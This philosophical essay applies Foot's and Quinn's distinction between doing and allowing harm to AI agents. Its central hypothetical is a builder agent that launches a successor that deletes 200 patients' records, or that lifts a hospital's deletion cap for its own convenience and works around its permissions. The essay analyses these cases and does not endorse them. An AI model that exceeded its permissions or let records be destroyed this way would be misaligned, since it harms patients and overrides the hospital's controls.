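# Does building an agent that later does harm count as doing harm? Foot's and Quinn's distinction applied to AI successors

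## Foot's distinction and an agent that builds another

In moral philosophy, the doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Someone who pushes a stranger into a river needs a much better excuse than someone who walks past a stranger already drowning there, although the stranger dies either way. Common-sense morality seems to contain something like this doctrine, but philosophers disagree about where the line between doing and allowing runs, and some deny that it matters. The modern debate began when Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, tried to explain the puzzling pair of judgments that the driver of a runaway tram may steer it towards one man to spare five, but a judge may not frame and execute one innocent man to spare five hostages from a mob.

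An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer without a person directing each step. Such an agent may write and start a second one. If the second agent then does harm, the first has not touched the victim, but the second would not exist without the first. Did the first agent do the harm or merely allow it? This matters in practice because people restrain AI agents with rules that forbid them to do certain things, and such rules may not cover harm that an agent merely allows.

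### Two boulders

Fiona Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013) gives two cases that differ in little except whether someone does harm or allows it. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once.

In the case called Push, a boulder blocks Bob's only road. He pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, who cannot get free. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He drives on, and the boulder kills Victor.

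Most people think Bob may drive on in Non-Interpose but may not push the boulder in Push. In both cases Victor dies, and Bob would die if he acted otherwise, so neither the size of the harm nor what Bob would lose by avoiding it can explain the difference. For readers who feel that a man may do anything to save his own life, Woollard suggests in *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) changing what Bob stands to lose. At some point they should reach a loss that would excuse letting the boulder hit Victor but not pushing it at him.

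The doctrine is a limited claim about justification. It allows that killing can be justified, as in self-defence, and that inaction can be inexcusable. Foot considers a man who lets his child starve as much a murderer as one who uses poison.

### Four relations to a harmful sequence

Foot developed her version of the distinction in papers of 1967, 1984 and 1985, and its central idea is clearest in the 1984 paper, *Killing and Letting Die*. She observes there that people think of a particular death as the result of a particular sequence of events. A coroner identifies such a sequence when stating what someone died of. One can then ask who started it. If a man dies of poisoning, whoever put the poison in his drink is, in Foot's special sense, "the agent" of his death.

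Foot needed a special sense because the verb "kill" is a poor guide. A person who has a rival killed has not strictly killed him, but the moral position seems to her just the same. A person who turns off a respirator might be said to kill the patient, yet Foot finds this morally indistinguishable from allowing him to die. The hired killing is suggestive for AI agents because it shows that acting through somebody else does not by itself turn doing harm into allowing it. The parallel is imperfect, since whoever hires a killer wants the death, while an agent that builds another may not want any harm.

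Foot admits that the sequence is sometimes impossible to single out. Her example is an old lawyers' puzzle about a man who sets off into the desert with two enemies, one of whom bores a hole in his water barrel while the other fills it with brine. She sets such cases aside, so her account may not settle similar ones in software, where several programs can each contribute to one failure.

Where the sequence is clear, a person can stand in four relations to it. Two of them count as doing harm.

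Initiating means starting a harmful sequence of events. In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012), Xiaofei Liu gives the example of setting fire to a building with people living in it.

Sustaining means keeping a harmful sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped, as when someone throws gasoline on a fire that is about to go out (again Liu's example). In a footnote to *Morality, Action, and Outcome* (1985), Foot groups sustaining with initiating because the person "initiates a new stage of the sequence rather than the sequence itself". *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (Woollard 2008) quotes the footnote and treats it as a repair to an account that had mentioned only initiating. The 1984 paper, at least as later reprinted, already has the phrase "originating or sustaining", so the repair may be older than the footnote. The repair is important because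 without it, Foot's account would imply that someone who fed a dying fire until it burned down a house had done no harm.

The other two relations are ways of merely allowing harm, and both go back to the 1967 paper. Enabling means removing a barrier that would have halted the sequence. In Foot's examples, someone pulls out a plug and the water flows, or opens a door and an animal gets out. Forbearing to prevent means not taking a step that would have halted the sequence, as when someone could stop a leaking tap but lets it run. Foot adds that the person must be able to intervene.

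All four relations hold between a person and the sequence that leads to one particular harm. Woollard illustrates this with Shelly Kagan's case of a king who saves his queen from choking and at the same moment stabs her in the thigh. The queen ends up better off, because choking was a worse danger than the stab wound. The king has still done her harm, because nothing else was about to wound her leg. So adding up gains and losses does not settle whether someone did a harm or allowed it.

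On Foot's account, a person merely allows harm when the harmful sequence is suitably independent of that person's behaviour. The threat need not have existed first, though readers often take Foot to require this. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, describes a driver who passes a trapped man whom a boulder is going to crush. The driver allows the death whether the boulder is rolling as he passes or comes loose several hours later. The survey concedes that Foot's account is of little use until someone explains what "suitably" means. It cannot mean that the harm would have happened whatever the driver did, because he could have stopped and freed the man.

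Foot also gives no test for telling sustaining a harmful sequence from enabling it. Pouring gasoline on a dying fire keeps it burning, and so does clearing away wet sand that was about to smother it. In both cases the fire would have gone out without the person's action, yet Foot counts the first as doing and the second as allowing. Woollard proposes asking whether the person's behaviour is part of the sequence or only removes an obstacle to it. If a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and someone kicks away the rock that would have stopped it, the kick is not part of the sequence. Pouring the gasoline is, because the gasoline is what burns. In her later work Woollard makes an exception for barriers that belong to the victim. If Victor's own car would have stopped a boulder from hitting him, she thinks that driving it away counts as doing harm to him.

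### An actor who stays at home

Foot holds that a person can do harm, rather than merely allow it, by failing to act. In her example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance will generally spoil it, and it would be strange to say that he merely allowed it to be spoiled. Woollard reads this as a case in which the actor initiates a very short sequence by an omission.

An action can also count as merely allowing something to happen. Opening a door is an action, but on Foot's account it only allows the animal to escape. Woollard borrows a clearer case from Jeff McMahan. A man who will be disfigured without an expensive operation snatches a wallet containing enough money to pay for it. The owner chases him and takes the wallet back, so the man goes without his operation. Although the owner acted to recover his wallet, he merely allowed the disfigurement.

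Not everyone accepts such cases. Warren Quinn, whose account is the main rival to Foot's, does start from action and inaction. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that he also thinks a person can do harm through an object, such as a train that takes them where they want to go.

Foot's best argument for keeping the two distinctions apart may be a remark about respirators. Existing respirators run until somebody turns them off, so ending treatment takes an action. If a respirator instead had to be turned on again each morning, ending treatment would take only an omission, but Foot says the moral problems would be the same. The remark also applies to software, where a programmer can often choose whether a process runs until something stops it or stops unless something renews it. If the whole moral difference lay between acting and omitting, changing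 that default could turn a wrong into a permissible omission, which is hard to believe.

### Why the line might matter

Foot thinks sorting cases by these four relations matters morally because the sorting corresponds to two kinds of rights, negative and positive. She took these terms from the jurist John Salmond in 1967. A negative right is a right not to be harmed by others, and a positive right is a right to have others do something for one's benefit. Each kind of right has a corresponding kind of duty, such as the negative duty not to kill or rob and the positive duty to look after one's children.

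This gives her an answer to the puzzle of the tram and the judge. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so his negative duty to the five conflicts with his negative duty to the one, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge, however, can help the hostages only by injuring an innocent man, and the duty to bring aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. Even the strictest positive duty can be outweighed. For example, a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children.

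In the 1984 paper, Foot connects the rights with the sequences through two stories about a rescue party racing in a jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. In Rescue I, the party hears of one more person in danger elsewhere and leaves him to die, because the five would die if it stopped to save him. In Rescue II, a man is trapped on the narrow road, safe unless someone drives over him, and the party can reach the five only by driving over him. The choice in both cases is between one death and five, but the party may drive on in Rescue I and must stop in Rescue II.

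Foot explains that violating a right to non-interference requires interfering, which means breaking into an existing sequence and starting a new one. Failing to save someone does not usually do that. So if a person has only a right to non-interference, others may let a harmful sequence run its course but may not start one. The same holds if the person also had a right to help but the needs of others have overridden it, which happens often because withholding help usually takes less justification than interfering. The person in Rescue I has lost whatever claim he had to the rescue party's time, but the man on the road still has a right not to be driven over.

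Liu objects that Foot doesn't explain why negative rights are stronger, and supports the claim mainly by appeal to cases. The objection is fair, but it only concerns whether the distinction matters as much as Foot claims. One can still use Foot's four relations to sort cases without settling that.

Her appeal to rights also explains why having merely allowed a harm is sometimes no defence. James Rachels argued that leaving a child to drown in a bathtub is as bad as pushing its head under, and concluded that the distinction between doing and allowing makes no moral difference. Foot agrees about this case, but replies that an adult owes a child positive duties of care, and that breaching a positive duty can be just as bad as breaching a negative one. Similarly, an agent in charge of something valuable may fail badly in a duty to protect it by merely allowing it to be destroyed.

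### The builder and its successor

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, the builder, to manage its file storage under the rule "do not delete patient records". Storage is running short, so the builder writes and starts a second agent, its successor, to free some space. The successor's computing time expires every hour, and the builder renews it each time. Then the builder sees that the successor is about to delete the records of 200 patients. The builder could stop it but does nothing, and the successor deletes the records.

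The harm here is real enough, even though nobody bleeds. A doctor may later prescribe a drug without knowing that the patient is allergic to it. The builder, however, has not itself deleted a single file. (How much the wording of its rule covers is a separate matter from whether it did the harm.)

AI agents already commonly hand work to one another. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for software developers, describes a loop in which a model can call tools or hand the task to a specialist agent. After a handoff, the software switches to the specialist and continues. The hospital's builder goes further because it writes the second agent itself.

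That step puts the builder in the position that human engineers occupy in most existing philosophy on machines and harm. Writing about driverless cars, Woollard notes that the car is the immediate agent, since it swerves or fails to swerve, while its designers are less directly involved. She warns against assuming that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral significance as doing the harm oneself. In the hospital case, the designer and the immediate agent are both machines, but the warning still applies. Even if the successor plainly does harm when it deletes the records, we still need to work out the builder's relation to that harm separately.

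The builder's conduct has four stages: building the successor, launching it, keeping it running, and failing to stop it. They occur together in this story but can occur separately. An agent might write the program and leave a technician to launch it, pay for the computing time of a program somebody else wrote, or only notice a stranger's program heading for the records. Whether an agent does harm or merely allows it may therefore differ from stage to stage.

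How to classify the builder's role depends largely on when the harmful sequence starts. If it starts when the successor is launched, the builder seems to have initiated it. If it starts only when the successor picks out those 200 records for deletion, the builder's earlier work looks more like opening a door. Foot's four relations do not determine which description is right.

Inaction at the last stage does not by itself show that the builder merely allowed the harm. That inaction resembles leaving a tap to leak, Foot's standard case of forbearing to prevent. But when Foot contrasts starting a fatal sequence with allowing one to continue, she adds a condition about the sequence that a person merely allows: "it being of course something that did not start by our agency". A stranger's program would meet that condition. Whether the builder's own successor meets it depends on what the builder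 did when it wrote the program and set it running.

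## Building and launching the successor

Suppose the hospital's builder writes the successor but never starts it, so no patient loses a record. Since no harm occurs, there is no harmful sequence. The builder may have been reckless, but it has neither done harm nor allowed any.

Now suppose the builder does start the program and the records disappear. Did the harmful sequence begin when the builder wrote the program, or only when the builder started it?

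In ordinary speech, we tend to attribute harm to whoever launches the successor rather than whoever builds it. In Foot's poisoning example, we would say that the person who poisoned the drink did the harm, not the chemist who made the poison. If a carpenter builds a cart and leaves it standing on a hill, and it later runs someone over, his work was necessary for the harm, but so was the work of the people who laid the road. The exception is a successor that starts itself. If the builder installs it with a timer that runs it at midnight, nobody needs to launch it later, so installing it starts the sequence of events, as setting a trap does.

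When the same agent builds and launches a program, we don't need to know exactly when the single sequence leading to the harm began. If it began with the launch, the agent initiated it by launching. If it began with the writing of the program, the launch opened a new stage of a sequence that would otherwise have come to nothing, and Foot counts that as doing harm too. This conclusion is harder to defend if launching a program is described as only removing whatever was holding it back. To judge that description, we need a test of what belongs to a harmful sequence, and Foot never gave one.

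### Chains of substantial facts

In *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), Woollard offers a test for whether a person's behaviour counts as doing harm. She treats a harmful sequence as a chain of facts, each of which holds because of the one before. The behaviour belongs to the chain, and so counts as doing harm, only if the relevant fact about it is "substantial" and so is every fact connecting it to the harm.

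Substantial facts "tell us of some change or addition to the world" (Woollard, quoted in Jacob Blair's 2015 review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*). Positive facts, about what is the case, are always substantial, while negative facts, about what is not the case, normally aren't. When someone removes a rock from the path of a rolling car, the removal is a positive fact, but it leads to the crash only because there is then no rock in the way. That second fact is negative and unremarkable, so the chain of substantial facts breaks there and the person has merely allowed the crash.

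There are two exceptions for negative facts. One covers facts that go against what people normally take for granted. Audiences assume that actors will turn up, so Foot's absent actor does harm. Similarly, a man who switches on a device that sucks the oxygen out of his neighbour's house kills the neighbour, even though the neighbour dies from a lack of oxygen.

The other exception covers missing barriers that belonged to the victim or to someone who had authorised their use to protect the victim. It also covers missing barriers to which the victim had a claim based on more than need. Woollard calls facts about such absences "relatively substantial", which is why she thinks that driving away Victor's own car does harm to him.

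A chain of this kind need not be a physical process. In Woollard (2019), *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, her examples of things that can form part of an unbroken sequence include a donation through internet banking and the enactment of a law. That makes her test easier to apply to software than one that follows pushes and collisions. For the hospital, the chain might run as follows:

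1. The builder wrote the successor's program.
2. The builder started the program.
3. The successor searched the hospital's storage for files to remove.
4. It picked out the records of 200 patients.
5. It deleted them.
6. When a doctor looked up one of those patients, the system held no allergy warning.
7. The doctor prescribed penicillin.
8. The patient had a severe reaction.

Facts 1 to 5 are positive. If the harm is the loss of the records, these facts complete the chain and the builder has done that harm, unless the successor's own choices break the chain. If the harm is the patient's reaction, the chain must also pass through fact 6, which is negative. But the missing warning goes against normal presuppositions, because doctors expect the system to warn them about a known allergy. The hospital also kept the warning to protect this very patient. Either reason is enough to make fact 6 substantial,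 so the chain reaches the patient unbroken.

The list begins with the writing of the program, so Woollard's test seems to make building part of the harmful sequence after all, at least once the program runs. But the server's existence is also a positive fact, so the test seems to make manufacturing the server part of the sequence too. Nobody would say that the manufacturer did harm to the patient, so something has to limit how far back the sequence can run. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard thinks that how the distinction applies to people who design machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. Until they do, launching is a firmer basis than building for the claim that the builder did harm.

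### Blair's objections

Blair argues that Woollard's test misclassifies some plain cases of doing harm. His objections all have counterparts in software.

Blair first attacks Woollard's appeal to presuppositions. A woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief steals the car, crashes and dies. She seems to have done harm, and Woollard can explain this by saying that people expect cars to have brakes. But Blair imagines a neighbourhood where owners routinely remove their brake cables and every thief knows it. The missing cable there goes against nobody's presuppositions, so on Woollard's account the woman would merely have allowed the death. Blair makes the same point about a war in which both sides regularly use bombs that burn up the oxygen. It is hard to believe that a soldier who suffocates people with such a bomb merely allows them to die because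 everyone is used to these bombs.

The same thing could happen in hospitals. If storage agents lost records so often that doctors stopped expecting to see allergy warnings, a missing warning would no longer go against their presuppositions. The long history of failure would then help to make what had counted as doing harm count as allowing it. Woollard can still say that the builder did harm to the patient, because the hospital kept the warning to protect the patient. She couldn't give this reply if the victim had no special claim to the missing barrier.

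In Blair's next case, Y is in a car at the top of a slope, and a large rock further down would stop the car before it reached a cliff. X pushes the car, the rolling car sets off a landslide, the landslide washes the rock away, and Y goes over the cliff. Clearly X has done harm, yet the push leads to Y's death partly through the absence of a rock, which is the kind of fact that is supposed to break a chain. Blair reports Woollard's reply that Y's death would still depend on X's push if somebody else had moved the rock. By contrast, if X had only removed a rock from the path of a car that was already rolling, and somebody else would have removed it anyway, the death would not depend on X.

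In a software version, the successor switches off the hospital's backups and then deletes the records. The loss is permanent only because there is no backup, but it would still depend on the builder's launch if a technician had switched off the backups instead. By Woollard's reply, the builder therefore does harm.

Blair objects that the reply seems to fail for an ordinary stabbing. A knife through the heart kills by stopping blood from reaching the brain. If the lack of blood had not depended on the attacker, the death would not have depended on him either, so stabbing looks like removing a rock. Woollard might say that we presuppose that blood flows, but then stabbing would count as merely allowing harm wherever stabbings were common. I think her rule about the victim's own barriers gives her a better answer, since a person's blood clearly belongs to that person.

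Blair's last objection concerns backup causes. Woollard requires that a person's behaviour make some difference to the causal chain, even if the victim would have died anyway. Blair imagines a gunman who pulls the trigger, not knowing that Jones has rigged the gun to fire at the same moment even if he does not. The bullet would have left the barrel either way, but the gunman obviously kills his victim. Woollard answers that if we look closely enough, we will always find some link that depends on the gunman, such as the pressure on the trigger. Blair doubts this because we can imagine a backup for any link, however small.

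This objection matters more for computers than for guns, since engineers routinely install standby systems. A second agent might have launched an identical successor in the same second. I think Woollard's 2008 paper gives the right answer. It describes an assassin who shoots Victor just before a colleague would have done so. The assassin kills Victor because his shot began the sequence that actually led to the death, whatever the colleague was about to do. Similarly, we can ask which program actually deleted the records and who started it, and we can often find out from the server's logs.

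Blair concludes that Woollard needs to say more about her test, which seems fair. But none of his objections is a reason to think that the builder merely allowed the deletion.

### The trigger and the trapdoor

A finished program is often held back, for example in a queue until someone approves it or in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach real files. The builder launches the successor by approving it or opening the sandbox. Described this way, launching removes a barrier, so Foot would class it as enabling.

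Jonathan Schaffer's *Causation by Disconnection* (2000) gives a good reason to distrust this description. In many guns, a catch called the sear holds back a coiled spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear aside, which releases the spring and fires the gun, so the gunman only removes a barrier. If removing a barrier merely allows what follows, then a gunman who shoots someone dead merely allows that person to die.

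One way out is to count every active removal of a barrier as doing harm. Quinn takes this view, and so does Jonathan Bennett, who explains the difference between doing and allowing in terms of positive and negative facts. The view gives the right answer about the gun but has trouble with a case of McMahan's. A man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give a tenth of the man's income to a starving village. He phones to stop the payment, and the villagers die. Most people think he let them die, even though he acted. Quinn suggested that "special amendments" might handle such cases, but *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out that he never explained what they were.

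Samuel Rickless, in *The Moral Status of Enabling Harm* (2011), argues the opposite, that enabling harm is always morally equivalent to allowing it. He therefore has to explain a case called Gallows, in which an innocent man stands on a trapdoor with a noose around his neck and someone pulls the lever that opens it. Pulling the lever looks like enabling, because it removes the only thing keeping the man from dying, but whoever pulls it surely kills him. Rickless replies that enabling requires a harmful sequence that already exists. Nothing threatened the man until the lever moved, so pulling it initiated the sequence.

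Two cases from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland show what this reply implies for launching. In Dislodge, a rock holds a cart in place at the top of a hill. Sue takes the rock away, and the cart rolls down and injures Bill. In Remove, the cart is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and Sue takes that rock away. Barry and Øverland count Dislodge as doing harm but not Remove. Launching a successor that is waiting in its sandbox is like releasing the parked cart in Dislodge.

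However, Rickless's reply has a weak point because it relies on whether a threat already existed, which is debatable for the gallows. Gravity was pulling the man down all along, just as the spring was pushing against the sear. Bradford Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, draws a clearer line by asking whether the barrier was already holding something back. The sear had been holding back the spring since somebody cocked the gun. Pulling the trigger interrupts this, so Skow counts it as causing the gun to fire. He contrasts it with a wartime case in which a fighter plane explodes before its pilot can go after an enemy bomber, which then destroys its target. The pilot had not yet begun to stop the bomber, so on Skow's view the explosion did not cause the target's destruction.

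By this test, the trapdoor and the rock under the parked cart were already at work, but the rock further down the hill was not. A sandbox that contains a running successor is also at work, so opening it would be a cause of whatever the successor then deletes.

Skow's distinction awkwardly implies that a doctor who turns off a respirator causes the patient's death, because the respirator is also at work when the doctor turns it off. Skow accepts this, but suggests that causing the death may be no worse than allowing it. The doctor only returns the patient to the state he would have been in if nobody had ever provided the machine, and leaving him in that state would have been permissible. This excuse doesn't apply to a builder that opens its own sandbox. Without the sandbox, the records would have been exposed to the successor from the start, and exposing them would not have been permissible.

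### Who put the barrier there?

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, McMahan (1993) argues that removing a barrier sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it. In his best-known examples, a person jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has just set up. In one version, the jumper's enemy pulls the net away. In another, the firefighter moves it to catch other people jumping from a different building. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper but the firefighter only lets him die.

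To explain the difference, he argues that someone who removes a barrier merely allows the harm if they provided the barrier themselves and it either needs more from them to keep working or is not yet operating. Otherwise, they do harm. The firefighter provided the net and it had not yet caught anyone, so he merely allows the death. The enemy does harm because he did not provide the net.

Rickless objects that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. He thinks that a passer-by who moved the net away from one person to save five would merely allow the death. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* answers with two cases that have the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife, who is trapped in a burning building. If he takes his own net from under a falling stranger, he seems to let the stranger die, but if the net belongs to the stranger, he seems to kill him. I find this a convincing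 answer to the point about malice, though it mainly shows that ownership matters.

The gallows case is a problem for McMahan's rule. Suppose the person who pulls the lever owns the trapdoor. Keeping this barrier shut then requires the continued use of his property, so it may not count as self-sustaining. If it doesn't, the rule wrongly implies that he merely allows the hanging.

A builder with its own sandbox is in the same position as this executioner, because it has put a barrier between the patients' records and a danger it created. McMahan designed his rule for people who withdraw help, and containing a danger one has created is hardly help. His three factors are therefore better reserved for barriers against threats from elsewhere.

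### Two ways of releasing an agent

In the first case, a builder writes the successor, runs it in a sandbox for a day and then lets it out, and the successor deletes the records. Rickless would say that the builder initiated the harmful sequence, since nothing threatened the records before. Skow would say that the builder caused the deletion. On Woollard's test, the missing sandbox is a negative fact, but the builder is also linked to the harm by having written and started the program. The loss would still depend on those actions if a technician had opened the sandbox instead. All these approaches imply that the builder did harm, except for McMahan's rule if it is applied mechanically.

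In the second case, the builder had no part in making the agent. An outside company's program is already deleting the hospital's folders, and a daily cap on deletions would stop it just before it reached the patients' records. The builder uses the same storage and lifts the cap because it slows the builder's own work. The outside program carries on and deletes the records.

The accounts disagree here. For Foot and Rickless, the builder merely allowed the harm by removing an obstacle to an existing sequence, while for Quinn and Bennett, the builder did harm. For Skow, lifting the cap caused the deletion if the outside program had already hit the cap and was waiting for the next day. If the program had not yet reached the cap, the builder only prevented the cap from stopping it later, which Skow does not count as causing the deletion.

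McMahan and Woollard would say the answer depends on whose cap it was. McMahan's rule implies that the builder merely allowed the harm if it had set the cap itself and the cap was not yet stopping anything, but did harm if the hospital's security staff had set it. Woollard similarly thinks Bob may drive his own car to hospital even if it is shielding Victor from a boulder, but may not take Victor's car.

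Unlike Bob, who owns his car, an AI agent usually owns nothing. The server, the storage and the cap all belong to the hospital or another company. On these two accounts, an AI that lifts a limit will therefore often be doing harm where a human owner would only have allowed it.

The builder may have another defence, since McMahan accepts that one person can act on behalf of another. He thinks a doctor who turns off a respirator with official permission lets the patient die, whereas an enemy who sneaks in and turns it off kills the patient. A builder with authority to adjust the cap resembles the doctor, and one that has worked around its permissions resembles the enemy. Woollard might not accept even authority as a defence if the patients themselves had a claim to the cap's protection.

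### A third category

Some philosophers conclude from such disagreements that removing a barrier is neither doing harm nor merely allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three versions of this view.

Matthew Hanser (1999) calls the third category "preventing people from being saved". He regards it as a different kind of conduct from allowing harm but morally equivalent to it, other things being equal. It is worse when the victim needed something that did not belong to the person who took it away. In practice, his view is therefore close to McMahan's. A builder that lifts somebody else's cap does something worse than one that lifts its own, which is something like standing by.

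Timothy Hall (2008) thinks "denials of resources" differ from both doing and allowing, in moral status as well as in kind. Whether it is wrong to deny someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to it, while the wrongness of pushing someone under a boulder does not depend on who owns the boulder. Hall also argues that rules about resources, unlike the basic rule against doing harm, do not rest on personal rights that people have before any political order exists. His view fits the hospital's cap quite well, because storage limits and permissions exist only where an institution has set them up.

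In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Barry and Øverland distinguish doing, enabling and merely allowing harm by asking two questions. Does the explanation of how someone was relevant to the harm refer to something they did? And does a complete causal process run from that action to the harm? A person does harm if both answers are yes, merely allows it if both are no, and enables it if there was a relevant action but no complete process. Barry and Øverland treat enabling as a separate category, while Foot used the term for one way of allowing. They also think a person must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it.

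Woollard agrees with much of this, but she objects that Barry and Øverland don't explain what makes a causal process complete. When Sue pushes a cart, energy passes from her to the cart. When she takes the rock from under the wheel of a parked cart, she releases energy that was already stored. Barry and Øverland accept both as complete processes without saying what they have in common, and they leave aside cases in which neither idea applies easily. Neither applies easily to software. Electricity flows when a program deletes a file, but tracing the current is no way to decide who did the harm. Woollard proposes asking about an "intact sequence" instead, which leads back to her substantial facts.

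Part of this dispute is about words. Woollard classes enabling harm as a form of allowing it, but she also thinks that allowing harm through an action differs morally from allowing it through inaction. The substantive disagreement is about whose barrier was removed, which is why she warns Barry and Øverland against treating all barrier removals alike.

### An experiment on enabling

Do people who have never read any of this treat enabling as a separate category? Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), ran three online experiments to find out, each with 240 participants in the United States. Every participant read one short story about John, Tom and a cart that injures Tom at the bottom of a hill. There were four stories:

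- **Push:** John pushes the cart down the hill.
- **Stayback:** the cart is already rolling, and John does not put a rock in its way.
- **Remove:** John takes away a rock that would have stopped the rolling cart.
- **Interpose:** John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the cart's way.

Each story had a culpable version, in which John knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it, and an innocent version, in which John could not have known. Each of the eight versions had 30 readers.

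Participants in the first experiment had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second experiment added "enabling harm" as a third option. In the third experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| Story | "Allowing", given two options | "Doing" / "allowing" / "enabling", given three options | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
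| Push, culpable | 17% | 80% / 7% / 13% | 6.17 |
| Push, innocent | 43% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 4.87 |
| Stayback, culpable | 90% | 3% / 77% / 20% | 4.27 |
| Stayback, innocent | 93% | 3% / 80% / 17% | 2.63 |
| Interpose, culpable | 40% | 33% / 13% / 53% | 6.00 |
| Interpose, innocent | 60% | 7% / 17% / 77% | 2.60 |
| Remove, culpable | 37% | 33% / 30% / 37% | 5.87 |
| Remove, innocent | 80% | 13% / 23% / 63% | 2.50 |

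When people had only two options, they disagreed much more about Remove and Interpose than about Stayback. When they could also choose "enabling", it was the most common answer in both versions of both stories. Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should replace the distinction between doing and allowing with one between doing, allowing, and enabling.

The evidence for that is weaker than it first looks. In the culpable version of Remove, eleven people chose "enabling", ten chose "doing" and nine chose "allowing". Over half of those who read the innocent version of Push also chose "enabling", although John had shoved the cart himself and nothing interrupted its path to Tom. Perhaps people use "enabling" partly as a milder term for unintended harm. None of the stories involved a parked cart with a rock under its wheel, which would have been the closest match to launching a program.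 The stories also didn't vary who owned the rock, so the experiments can't test the factor that Woollard and McMahan care about most.

The compensation ratings are more informative. When John knew what would happen, people thought he owed Tom about as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart, and clearly more than for standing by. When he could not have known, they thought he owed about as little for removing the rock as for standing by. If people judge software the same way, they will see a builder that lifts a limit without being able to foresee the result as much like a bystander. They will hold a builder that knows which files the other program will reach next almost as responsible as if it had launched that program itself.

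## Keeping the successor running

Someone may have to keep a program running for months after its launch. Suppose a hospital technician wrote and started the storage program, then put the builder in charge of running it. The builder had no part in the launch, so it can do harm only through the way it runs the program.

### Renewal and cancellation

In a version of the case called Renewal, the program's computing time runs out every hour unless the builder renews it. Just before ten o'clock, the builder sees that the records of 200 patients come next on the program's list. The builder renews the time anyway, and a second later the program deletes the records.

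In the other version, Cancellation, the program runs until someone cancels it. Just before ten, the builder sees the same list. One command would stop the program, but the builder doesn't send it, and a second after ten the program deletes the records.

In both versions, the patients lose the same records at the same moment, and the builder knew what was coming and could easily have prevented it. Foot's distinction still separates the two. In Renewal, the program would have stopped at ten, but the builder kept it going, which is what Foot means by sustaining a harmful sequence. In Cancellation, the program needed nothing from the builder to keep running, and the builder failed to intervene. That looks like forbearing to prevent, so the builder merely allowed the loss.

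Granting a program another hour of computing time looks like part of the sequence, because a program runs on computing time much as a fire burns gasoline. Someone might object that the hourly limit is a barrier, so renewing the time counts only as enabling. This objection is stronger if the server has plenty of processing power and only a timer stops the program each hour. Resetting that timer is more like clearing wet sand away from a fire. Even here, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* suggests that Foot should count removing a barrier that belongs to the victim as sustaining. A timer that the hospital installed to protect its files fits this description fairly well, but one that the builder set up for its own convenience would not.

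Foot's definition also runs into trouble if a standby scheduler would have renewed the program's time had the builder not done so. The program would not then "otherwise have stopped", so, read literally, the definition implies that the builder sustained nothing. A case of Woollard's suggests a less literal reading. A heavy rock is rolling down a tunnel towards a fork, with Victim trapped in one branch and nobody in the other. Jones reaches through a hole and pushes the rock into Victim's branch. The rock might have gone that way anyway, but Jones still seems to bring about the death because he moved the fatal sequence forward. Similarly, the builder still seems to have sustained the program, because it deleted the records in an hour that the builder had granted, whatever the scheduler would have done.

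Renewal can also turn into something like Cancellation partway through an hour. Suppose the builder has already renewed the program's time when it learns, at 10:20, that the program will reach the records at 10:40. The renewal still sustained the harmful sequence, because people can do harm without knowing it, as when a driver runs over somebody he hasn't seen. Ignorance may excuse the renewal, but the builder knows what will happen when it fails to cancel at 10:20.

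Some programs run for as long as the program supervising them runs, without needing to be renewed or cancelled. A builder supervising such a successor would keep it running merely by continuing to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar human case from Jonathan Bennett. A man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Any movement by him would let her breathe, but he stays still and she suffocates. He seems to do harm without moving. Foot can accept this, since she never tied doing to action, and she could say the same of a builder that keeps a harmful successor running in this way.

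### The most direct contribution

Quinn thinks Foot's categories are hard to apply. His main counterexample is a man who always refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day the man has to rush off to save five friends, and the neighbour freezes. Quinn thinks the man clearly allows this death, but cannot find any threat that was already under way when the man left. Rickless replies that the worsening weather and the neighbour's frailty were enough of a threat. That seems right, but Woollard grants Quinn that Foot still needs to explain why the failure to refuel is not itself part of the threat.

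Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, starts from the difference between action and inaction. A person may contribute to a harm in several ways, and Quinn looks for the most direct one. One contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other.

Foot's two rescue stories show how this works. In Rescue I, the party drives off to save five people, which explains the one man's death only by explaining why the party didn't save him. Its most direct contribution to his death is therefore the failure to save him, which is an inaction. In Rescue II, the party's most direct contribution is the action of driving over the man on the road. Quinn calls the first case harmful negative agency and the second harmful positive agency, which are his versions of allowing harm and doing it.

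Quinn would agree with Foot about Renewal, where the builder's most direct contribution is the renewal itself. He would also agree with her about the simplest form of Cancellation. Suppose the builder was busy compressing X-ray images at ten. This work helps to explain the loss of the records only because it explains why the builder sent no command to cancel. The builder's most direct contribution is not sending the command, which is an inaction.

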